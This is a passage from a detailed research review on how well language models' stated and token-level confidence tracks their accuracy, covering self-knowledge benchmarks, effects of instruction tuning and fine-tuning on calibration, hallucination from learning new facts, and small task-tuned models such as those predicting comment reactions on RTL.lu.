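| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

These differences suggest one reason a model's confidence can be informative in one domain and useless in another. If models judge difficulty from features such as length and vocabulary, their confidence will be informative only where those features predict mistakes. The features seem to predict mistakes for recalled facts but not for legal tasks. Moran and Whiting did not vary these features experimentally, so the evidence is correlational.

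The researchers also tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. When one model expressed confidence and another did not, the confident one was only slightly more likely to do better. On most benchmarks, even this advantage disappeared between models of similar accuracy. In six of seven comparisons, the average response of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than 20 repeated judgements by the model itself. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.74 for the average and 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgements.

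MATH was the exception, because confidence there still predicted which of two equally accurate models would solve a problem. Almost all of this effect came from pairing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting call this a confound, since they wanted to measure self-knowledge without an attempt. For a user, attempting the problem is still a good basis for confidence, though it probably helps more in mathematics than with an obscure birthday, which reasoning cannot supply. If confidence has different sources in recall and reasoning, this could also help explain why confidence training on one family of tasks may not transfer to another.

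The title's claim that models show no signs of self-knowledge is too broad, because the test used single yes-or-no responses, which can't register small differences in confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts among questions of similar difficulty, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. It measured difficulty by how many of the other three models solved a question. This gives only four levels, so questions at the same level still differed somewhat in difficulty.

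### GPQA and SimpleQA with the formats swapped

Ackerman's *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* compares reasoning and recall without asking models for a confidence value. In its Delegate Game, a model can either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen in earlier rounds. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate and score higher than it did when it had to answer everything.

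Eight of eleven models improved their scores by more than chance on GPQA, but only two did so on SimpleQA. This may be because models can assess their reasoning better than their memory, or because GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA isn't. To separate these explanations, Ackerman removed the options from GPQA and had Claude Opus 4 write wrong options for the SimpleQA questions.

Question format explained much of the gap. Adding answer options to the factual questions let several models succeed where they had failed, and removing the options from the reasoning questions made success much harder. This is evidence from an intervention, since the format changed while the subject matter stayed the same. But options also make questions easier, so the result doesn't separate the effect of recognition from that of difficulty.

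Ackerman then looked at why models had failed. GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed on too many. DeepSeek's model often changed right answers to wrong ones between the first test and the game. Such changes hurt performance more on open factual questions, where a guess is almost never right, than on questions with four options.

To exclude these effects, Ackerman calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether its original answer had been right. On this measure the four question sets differed much less, and most models did better than chance on all of them. The highest correlation was 0.32, so the models had a limited ability to recognise their likely mistakes in both reasoning and recall. Part of the correlation may come from clues in the questions, such as their length. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in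 LLMs* likewise concludes from two behavioural tests that these abilities are coarse and depend on context.

### City populations and blurred images

Each token probability comes from a logit, a raw score the model computes for every candidate token. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between the logits of two possible answers reflects the evidence for them. They used three non-reasoning models that accept images, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and one reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3.

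In the simplest tasks, a model judged the contrast, size or shape of objects in an image. The researchers controlled how clear the difference was and made many images at each level of difficulty. Within each level, answers with a larger logit difference were more likely to be right, so the logits reflected more than the level of difficulty.

A stricter test used the models' mistakes. If two patches differ greatly in contrast, a model should choose the wrong one only when its internal evidence barely favors it. As the task gets easier, the logit difference should therefore grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones. The models showed this pattern in every usable combination of model and task except Gemma 3 on contrast.

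When Qwen 2.5 7B judged which of two cities had more people, a task that depends on memory, it was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons. Its logit difference still reflected how likely each answer was to be right, so a model can have a useful internal signal even in a domain where it is often wrong.

The result is unclear for more complex reasoning. The models counted objects in blurred images or checked whether an object was present. Larger logit differences still predicted right answers after accounting for blur, but the differences for wrong answers didn't shrink as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues say the signal may not have failed, because nobody knows what evidence a model should use in such a task or how blur affects that evidence.

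A good internal signal also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the contrast task, the researchers let a model withhold its answer and told it to do so unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were right. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were right. The researchers describe this behaviour as near-optimal, which fits how well the model ranked its answers, but it withheld far too many for a 60% threshold.

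### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its accuracy, but calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. The comparison covers only one model and one question format, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

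Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in many open models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed in meaning. On four datasets, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

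The proposed explanation is that a model can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give that answer. This is easier when the question is the capital of France than when it is a problem that takes a page of working. Calibration could therefore be worse in domains that require long reasoning, at least by this measure. An intervention that changed the response style had an effect that fits the theory, but only one of the theory's three steps has been fully proved.

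Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found a less consistent effect of instruction tuning. They tested 41 small open models on 500 requests to a voice assistant, which the models had to sort into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. Confidence was the token probability of the whole answer. Eight of the models had both a base version and an instruction-tuned version:

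| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4% | 0.074 | 34.2% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6% | 0.098 | 58.0% | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.2% | 0.220 | 65.0% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 0.173 | 62.4% | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 0.157 | 29.6% | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.4% | 0.380 | 43.8% | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 0.396 | 64.2% | 0.329 |
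| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65.0% | 0.171 | 62.2% | 0.249 |

Calibration got worse in five of the eight pairs and better in three. Average ECE barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.211. If tuning were equally likely to help or harm, five or more pairs would get worse 36% of the time. Some changes, such as the one for Llama-3.2-1B, are small enough to be chance. The Qwen2.5-1.5B result is also doubtful because the paper gives two different accuracies for the tuned version, 58.0% and 46.9%.

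The results may be mixed partly because base models can be underconfident. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right on 68.8% of requests. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.312 of its ECE of 0.396, and the remaining 0.084 or more must be underconfidence. Training that raises confidence would improve calibration in a model like this and worsen it in one that is already overconfident. The results may also depend on how confidence is measured, because a base model can divide its probability among several wordings of the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

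*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning models that accept images improved calibration on some datasets and worsened it on others, with improvement more common. Post-training could therefore contribute to differences in calibration between domains. Narrow fine-tuning can also cause overfitting to the training examples.

Post-training may also set a general level of confidence that carries across domains. Moran and Whiting found that models quick to say yes on one benchmark tended to do the same on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A general confidence level could help explain why some models' confidence barely changes with task difficulty.

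### Interventions and the MMLU ranking

The best causal evidence is for answer format and response style, because researchers changed each while keeping the models and subject matter the same. Kumaran and colleagues also changed the visual evidence directly and observed the effect on the logits. Comparisons of base and tuned models show the overall effect of post-training, but not which part is responsible, because developers change many things at once. The evidence for a shared scale of difficulty is correlational. The rare-fact argument is a mathematical result about error rates, and none of these studies shows that rare facts in a particular field cause overconfidence there.

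In Cacioli's study of 33 models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. No single cause yet explains this pattern. The weak results may be due to Cacioli asking for answers without reasoning first. Reasoning models seem to base their confidence in mathematics partly on their attempt to solve the problem, and asking for an immediate answer could have removed that attempt. But this wouldn't explain the good result in professional subjects, especially since confidence was almost unrelated to performance on LegalBench. Giving the same models the same MMLU questions with and without reasoning would show whether the missing attempt is responsible.

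## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to confidence?

Ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning trains a model on right answers, with no target for its confidence. It might still improve calibration, because the usual training loss, log loss, is lowest on average when confidence matches the chance of being right. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the model is still seeing new examples or repeating ones it has already learned.

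### 80% accuracy at 99% confidence

Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of two-way questions right and has the same confidence p in every answer. During training, each question it gets right pushes its confidence up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each question it gets wrong pushes it down by an amount proportional to p. (These are the slopes of log loss with respect to the logit.) While the questions are new, the pushes balance when

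0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.2 × p,

which gives p = 0.8, so the model is well calibrated.

On later passes over the same questions, the model starts to memorise the answers it originally got wrong. Once it gets every training question right, all of them push its confidence up. The push weakens as confidence approaches 100%, but it never reaches zero. If this higher confidence carries over to new questions, where accuracy is still 80%, the losses are:

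| Confidence | Log loss on memorised questions | Expected log loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61, so nearly all of it comes from the 20% of answers that are wrong. Accuracy on held-out questions hasn't changed and the training loss has improved, so a developer who watches only those two numbers won't notice that the model is now overconfident by 19 points. Log loss on the held-out questions would reveal the problem.

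### Questions the model already knows

Earlier research on this kind of overfitting mostly studied networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model can already answer many of the training questions before fine-tuning. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how this prior knowledge affects calibration. They sorted the training questions by having the model answer each one with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. They called a question known if the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt, and unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when its answers were sampled with some randomness.

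They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equally sized mixtures of questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of school science. The mixtures ranged from all unknown to all known questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the share of known questions, and even replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones raised it. Accuracy showed no consistent trend. Calibration followed the same pattern in three other models, on open medical questions, and when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter.

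When Llama3-8B trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. By step 600, its confidence averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.77. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and AUROC reached 0.85.

The balance of pushes in the earlier example can explain this difference. The model gets known questions right from the start, so they push its confidence up even on the first pass. It starts out wrong on unknown questions, so they push its confidence down. The log loss is 0.1 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, but 2.3 when it gives that answer only 10%. The all-unknown mixture is also unusual because the model's first choice was wrong on every question in it. The good calibration may come partly from the model learning to distrust that choice.

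Deleting known questions from an ordinary training set did not consistently improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, but got worse on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved as they removed known questions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the worse calibration on OpenBookQA.

### An extra loss term for known questions

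The researchers' own method, CogCalib, keeps all the training questions but adds a term to the loss for the known ones:

L = log loss + I × α × L_cal

Here I is 1 if the log loss on an example is at or below a threshold, which suggests that the model has already learned the answer, and 0 otherwise. The number α sets the strength of the extra term, L_cal, which discourages extreme confidence. One version of L_cal uses label smoothing. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target probability for the right answer is about 90% instead of 100%, so raising the probability above that target no longer lowers the smoothed loss. A second version penalizes large gaps between logits, and a third penalizes distributions concentrated on one answer.

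Because the model's knowledge changes during training, CogCalib regularly updates the threshold to the value that best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. For Llama3-8B, this correctly sorted about 99% of multiple-choice questions and about 84% of open-ended ones.

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on new questions from each dataset used in training. WinoGrande questions require choosing which of two words fits a sentence, and BoolQ questions have yes-or-no answers. The CogCalib column shows the average across CogCalib's three versions.

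| Training set | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | ECE, plain fine-tuning | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 20.5% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

On average, CogCalib reduced ECE by 65% compared with plain fine-tuning and by 56% compared with temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidences after training. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Applying the extra term to every question lowered accuracy, which supports the researchers' decision to apply it only to known ones.

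The plain fine-tuned models gave their answers close to 100% confidence. A model with 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. For these models, that would be 15.2% on OpenBookQA and 9.9% on BoolQ. Their actual ECE was between 74% and 96% of their error rate across the five datasets.

These results don't show that fine-tuning caused the overconfidence, because the tables don't include results from before fine-tuning. The models were all instruction-tuned and may already have been overconfident. The comparison with temperature scaling may also overstate CogCalib's advantage. A single temperature can lower average confidence to match accuracy, so an ECE of 15.4% after scaling on the small WinoGrande set suggests that the temperature, chosen using only 80 questions, was a poor fit.

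### New facts and hallucination

Training on unknown questions may improve calibration, but it can also encourage hallucination. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the sorting method that Wang and colleagues used, found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As a model eventually learns the unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew falls, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples learned. Stopping training early avoids much of this loss.

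*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about simple facts, such as the capital of a country. The model already knew the answers to 8,000 of the questions and did not know the answers to another 8,000. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the model was trained only on questions it could already answer, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%.

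New facts seem to interfere with old ones that have similar representations in the model. After learning that a fictional city, "Bergadena", is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. They also reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalizes output probabilities that differ from those of an earlier copy of the model.

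*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the original effect in open-domain instruction data, so the effect isn't limited to artificial lists of facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues found that adding a small number of known examples late in training also reduces hallucination.

Fine-tuning on unknown data can both increase hallucination and improve calibration. Hallucination here means lower accuracy on old facts, while calibration depends on the gap between accuracy and confidence. In an invented example, accuracy falls from 93% to 78% and average confidence falls from 98% to 80%. The model makes about three times as many mistakes, but its overconfidence falls from 5 points to 2.

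The training questions also differ. Learning which country a town is in reveals nothing about other towns, so the model can only memorise the answer. From a science question it got wrong, the model may learn something that helps with other questions. Timing may also matter. Training on an unknown question can lower the model's confidence while it still gets the answer wrong, but the damage to its knowledge of other facts comes when it memorises the answer. Training for fewer passes might therefore preserve the benefit to calibration while limiting hallucination.

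This explanation still needs a direct test, because Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. Dang and colleagues also cite a finding that complicates it. After a model learns new facts, it gives the new answers a higher probability even in unrelated contexts, which could make some of its hallucinations more confident. A study could test the explanation by tracking both accuracy and confidence on previously known facts as the number of passes increases.

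### Six models before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether existing confidence scores remain useful after fine-tuning. It covers six models, twelve confidence scores and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, reading comprehension questions from SQuAD and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The study measures discrimination, using the prediction-rejection ratio, although it describes its results as calibration. To compute this ratio, it removes the least confident answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest. A value of 1 means confidence ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

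The ratio fell in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104, with 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises statistically significant. But these counts don't cleanly separate harm from benefit. Some of the twelve scores, such as entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, so a fall in their ratio means that they have become more informative. The results for average token probability, which is higher when the model is more confident, are easier to interpret:

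| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | +0.21 | +0.63 | −0.47 |
| Flan-T5 Base | +0.34 | +0.13 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.12 | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.22 |

After fine-tuning, discrimination improved for all six models on SQuAD and for five on translation, but got worse for four on mathematics. The effect therefore depends on the task, though some of the smaller changes are within the variation between training runs. The pre-fine-tuning values are also a questionable baseline, because the models often continued the text instead of attempting the task.

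Token probability also rose during training whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, token probability increased in 53% of comparisons between consecutive training passes, but token probability and answer quality increased together in only 8% of comparisons. In many of the cases where only probability rose, the answer may have stayed equally good. The overfitting mechanism would produce this pattern of rising confidence with little change in quality. If the rise were the same for every answer, it would harm calibration without affecting discrimination.

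In one example, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning can't, with a score of 0.70. The study also concludes that scores based on the consistency of repeated answers tend to become underconfident. That conclusion is less certain because the score the study examined measures variation, which is higher when the model is less confident.

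### Supervised training compared with rewards and preferences

Fine-tuning can also use rewards or preferences instead of example answers. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of questions that look the same to the model, and answer B is right for the rest. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. If the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

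0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the model does best by always choosing A. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this reasoning in *Know When You're Wrong* to argue that supervised training tends towards calibrated probabilities and reinforcement learning towards overconfidence.

The study compared three methods of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, using the same data from seven tasks. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The third was DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

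| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3% |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7% |

Supervised training gave by far the best calibration and discrimination. Higher accuracy explains little of the improvement in ECE. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 25.5% to 5.0% even though accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 52.5%. The original model's confidence values were also nearly useless for estimating accuracy. When the researchers sorted its BoolQ answers into ten groups by confidence, nine groups had average confidence that rounded to 100%, although their accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After supervised training, the second-lowest group had an average confidence of 75.5% and an accuracy of 75.2%.

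GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO noticeably reduced AUROC, so the summary's claim that they degraded the reliability of confidence is too strong. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but on TriviaQA GRPO reduced ECE by 6.4 points while accuracy rose by only 0.2. In this experiment, both methods improved calibration much less than supervised training did.

The supervised training was also partly confidence training. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct, and the training data included examples of this judgement. The four classification tasks are better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because confidence there was the probability of the label itself. Their average ECE fell from 16.5% to 2.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a well-calibrated model, at least on new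 questions from the tasks used in training.

### Small datasets and repeated passes

Plain supervised fine-tuning left an ECE of 10% to 20% in the study by Wang and colleagues but about 2% on Xie and colleagues' classification tasks. How often the models trained on the same examples may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues used 35,000 examples and trained for 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, or about one and a half passes. Their model was therefore usually training on examples it hadn't seen before, so its mistakes could still lower its confidence. Wang and colleagues used between 580 and 8,427 training examples for each of the five multiple-choice tasks, but don't report the number of passes. The two studies also used different models, training data and learning rates.

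Small datasets make overfitting more likely because a model can memorise a few hundred answers quickly, and further passes over the data then mainly raise its confidence. Small datasets also leave the model less accurate on new questions, as the two versions of WinoGrande in Wang and colleagues' study show. Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 78.0% and an ECE of 20.5% after training on 580 questions, and 84.5% and 14.8% on the same test after training on 2,258. ECE fell by slightly less than accuracy rose, so the larger dataset seems to have lowered ECE by improving accuracy, not by making the model less confident.

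*Confident in a Confidence Score* found that the length of training also affects discrimination. Over ten passes, the prediction-rejection ratio fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. The number of examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations when the number of passes was fixed, but in only 13 when the number of training steps was fixed, so part of the apparent effect of dataset size came from the number of training steps.

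Bayesian low-rank adapters are one proposed remedy for small datasets. Ordinary low-rank adaptation learns a single value for each adapter weight, even though many other values may fit a few hundred examples almost as well. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Yang and colleagues (2023) train the adapter as usual, then estimate how much the weights could change before the fit to the training data became clearly worse.

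The model's prediction is then an average over plausible weights. If five plausible adapters give an answer probabilities of 99%, 96%, 90%, 70% and 45%, the average is 80%, whereas the best-fitting adapter alone might give 99%. If the training data determine the answer, the adapters will agree and confidence will stay high. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the plausible adapters make with the same confidence.

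Wang and colleagues tested two ways of averaging predictions that are simpler than Bayesian adapters, which they didn't test. Averaging three separately fine-tuned models reduced Llama3-8B's mean ECE over the five datasets from 14.5% to 10.1%. Averaging four predictions from one model, with a random part of the network switched off each time, reduced it to 12.6%. This is indirect evidence that averaging helps, although CogCalib reached 5.0% with one prediction per question.

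### Outside the trained domain

After fine-tuning Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, Wang and colleagues also tested it on other science questions and on four groups of MMLU subjects. The CogCalib column here gives results for the version that penalizes concentrated distributions.

| Test questions | Accuracy, plain fine-tuning | ECE, plain fine-tuning | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (in-domain) | 84.8% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
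| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| Culture | 79.5% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Business | 79.2% | 18.4% | 3.8% |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2% | 6.3% |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4% | 9.5% |

With plain fine-tuning, ECE was lowest on OpenBookQA. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or between 96% and 98% on all seven sets. The model was therefore about as confident on psychology questions as on the science questions it had trained on, although it was 11 points less accurate on psychology.

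CogCalib's ECE was often lower outside the trained domain than inside it. The model may have been underconfident on OpenBookQA, in which case lower accuracy elsewhere would have narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence. CogCalib's advantage over plain fine-tuning also held for Llama2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. The published out-of-domain table for Mistral-7B is a copy of the one for Llama2-13B, so it provides no evidence about Mistral-7B.

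Fine-tuning on a field's questions doesn't guarantee better calibration elsewhere in that field. After plain fine-tuning on open-ended questions from MedMCQA, Llama3-8B was 59.2% accurate on both the health and economics questions in MMLU. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on health (16.5%) than on economics (14.1%), so medical training gave it no visible calibration advantage in health. However, the health questions were multiple-choice, so they differed from the training questions in format as well as exact subject.

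*Confident in a Confidence Score* found that confidence after fine-tuning was slightly higher for SQuAD and GSM8K questions that resembled the training examples. A stronger effect could be useful because confidence would fall on unfamiliar subjects. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that confidence barely fell when they switched from science questions to history or psychology questions. Testing the original Llama3-8B on the same questions would show whether fine-tuning caused this overconfidence or failed to remove it.

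## Are small models trained on one labelled task better calibrated than general-purpose models?

Narrow fine-tuning is most likely to improve calibration when a model chooses from a fixed set of answers and has trained on many labelled examples from the setting where people will use it. With enough labelled data, small fine-tuned models tend to be more accurate on such tasks than large models without task training, according to the literature review in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026). Fine-tuning can also make a model far better calibrated than it was before. It is less clear that the fine-tuned model is better calibrated than a strong general-purpose model, because two recent comparisons recorded their strongest general-purpose model's answers but not its confidence.

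### Likes and dislikes on a Luxembourgish news site

On RTL.lu, the website of Luxembourg's main news broadcaster, readers can like or dislike each other's comments. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict these reactions. They used two open models from Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B and Ministral 3 8B, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained at least three earlier comments with the reader's reaction to each, followed by a new comment. The model answered 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. The model's confidence was the token probability of its answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 added up to 100%.

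Nobody could predict these reactions perfectly. The models weren't given the news articles being discussed, and a reader may react differently to similar comments on different days. About 75% of the comments were in Luxembourgish, which has around 400,000 native speakers.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers, in a single pass, and tested them on 13,759 cases from 783 other readers. They also tested a simple count that ignored the content of the new comment. If a reader had liked seven of ten earlier comments, the count predicted another like with 70% confidence.

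| Predictor | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Likes ranked above dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of past likes | 59.0% | 64.8% | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.549 |
| Ministral 3 3B, untuned | 49.1% | 65.6% | 0.165 | 0.281 | 0.613 |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 70.5% | 0.009 | 0.188 | 0.760 |
| Ministral 3 8B, untuned | 53.6% | 73.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.587 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 75.3% | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.825 |

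The last column is an AUROC, but it measures how well the predictor separates likes from dislikes, not right answers from wrong ones.

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model was overconfident by 17 points and the larger one by 20, and the count did better than both on accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score. The larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated, because its confidence was 8 points higher than the smaller model's and its accuracy only 4.5 points higher.

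The untuned models picked up some information from the comments, since they separated likes from dislikes better than the count did. But their answers don't seem to have reflected the base rate, meaning how common each answer is. About 61% of the reactions in the dataset were likes, so always answering "like" would have been right that often. The 3B model ranked comments better than chance but still got fewer than half right, so it probably answered "dislike" far too often.

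After fine-tuning, the 8B model's ECE was 0.006, about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a test of this size. Calibration improved because accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, bringing it closer to the model's average confidence, which rose by only 2. Confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 74.9% on right answers and 72.0% on wrong ones, compared with 78.3% and 66.2% afterward.

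A program that gave every comment a 61% chance of a like would also have a low ECE, but its Brier score would be about 0.24, much worse than the fine-tuned models' scores.

Oddly, the untuned 8B model became more accurate but less confident as it was given more of a reader's past reactions. After fine-tuning, its accuracy and confidence both rose with longer histories.

The study's main gap is that it doesn't compare calibration with a stronger general-purpose model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with its reasoning turned off, got 68.7% of the cases right without any task training, 7 points below the fine-tuned 8B model and 2 below the 3B. Schwager and colleagues report no calibration figures for it because Google's standard interface doesn't provide the token probabilities. They could instead have asked Gemini to state its confidence or sampled several answers. The study therefore shows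 that fine-tuning calibrated the Ministral models, but not whether they are better calibrated than Gemini.

The language may also have put the untuned models at a disadvantage. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) cites earlier research in which multilingual models were worse calibrated in languages with little training text. Fine-tuning might improve calibration less on an English site, where an untuned model would already be better calibrated.

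### What the labels teach

Labels from the setting of use show a model how common each answer is and how often the outcome differs between cases it can't tell apart. A prompt rarely contains this information. If 75 of 100 training cases that the model can't distinguish end in a like, log loss pushes its probability for "like" towards 75%. An untuned model may detect that a comment suits the reader's taste, but it has no good basis for estimating whether such readers press "like" 60% or 95% of the time. Training in a single pass over the data also helps calibration by limiting memorisation.

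The closest evidence that models learn a task's noise from its labels comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) of Intel fine-tuned Laya, a version of Answer.AI and LightOn's ModernBERT-large with about 395 million parameters. Laya is an encoder, a type of model that reads a text and scores the possible answers instead of writing one. It was fine-tuned to sort short messages, for example by department or urgency. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote and labelled the messages, 2,818 for training and 1,065 for testing.

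Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with other options chosen at random and left the test labels alone:

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | 24.4% |

The model went from overconfident to heavily underconfident because its confidence fell much faster than its accuracy. It seems to have learned how often its answers would match the labels, including the wrong ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, a model that is right 83.5% of the time will match the label about 0.835 × 0.8 = 67% of the time. The model's average confidence was 71%, much closer to 67% than to its real accuracy of 83.5%.

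Laya's training program sets aside a tenth of the training messages to adjust the model's confidence. Those messages had wrong labels too, so the experiment can't fully separate this effect from the effect of wrong labels on that adjustment. Each noise level also had only one run.

A model should learn noise that is part of what it has to predict, but not noise from labelling errors. On RTL.lu, the model has to predict readers who are themselves unpredictable, so lower confidence is correct. If support messages are wrongly labelled, a model that learns to allow for those errors will be underconfident in its correct answers.

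### Fine-tuned encoders against models with no task training

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of the claim. Models had to decide whether each of 12,633 social media test posts expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. The posts came from ten public datasets in five languages.

The task-tuned models were two small encoders, one from the company tabularis.ai and the other, XLM-EMO, from Bocconi University. Both are versions of Meta's XLM-R that had already been trained on emotion data. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each dataset.

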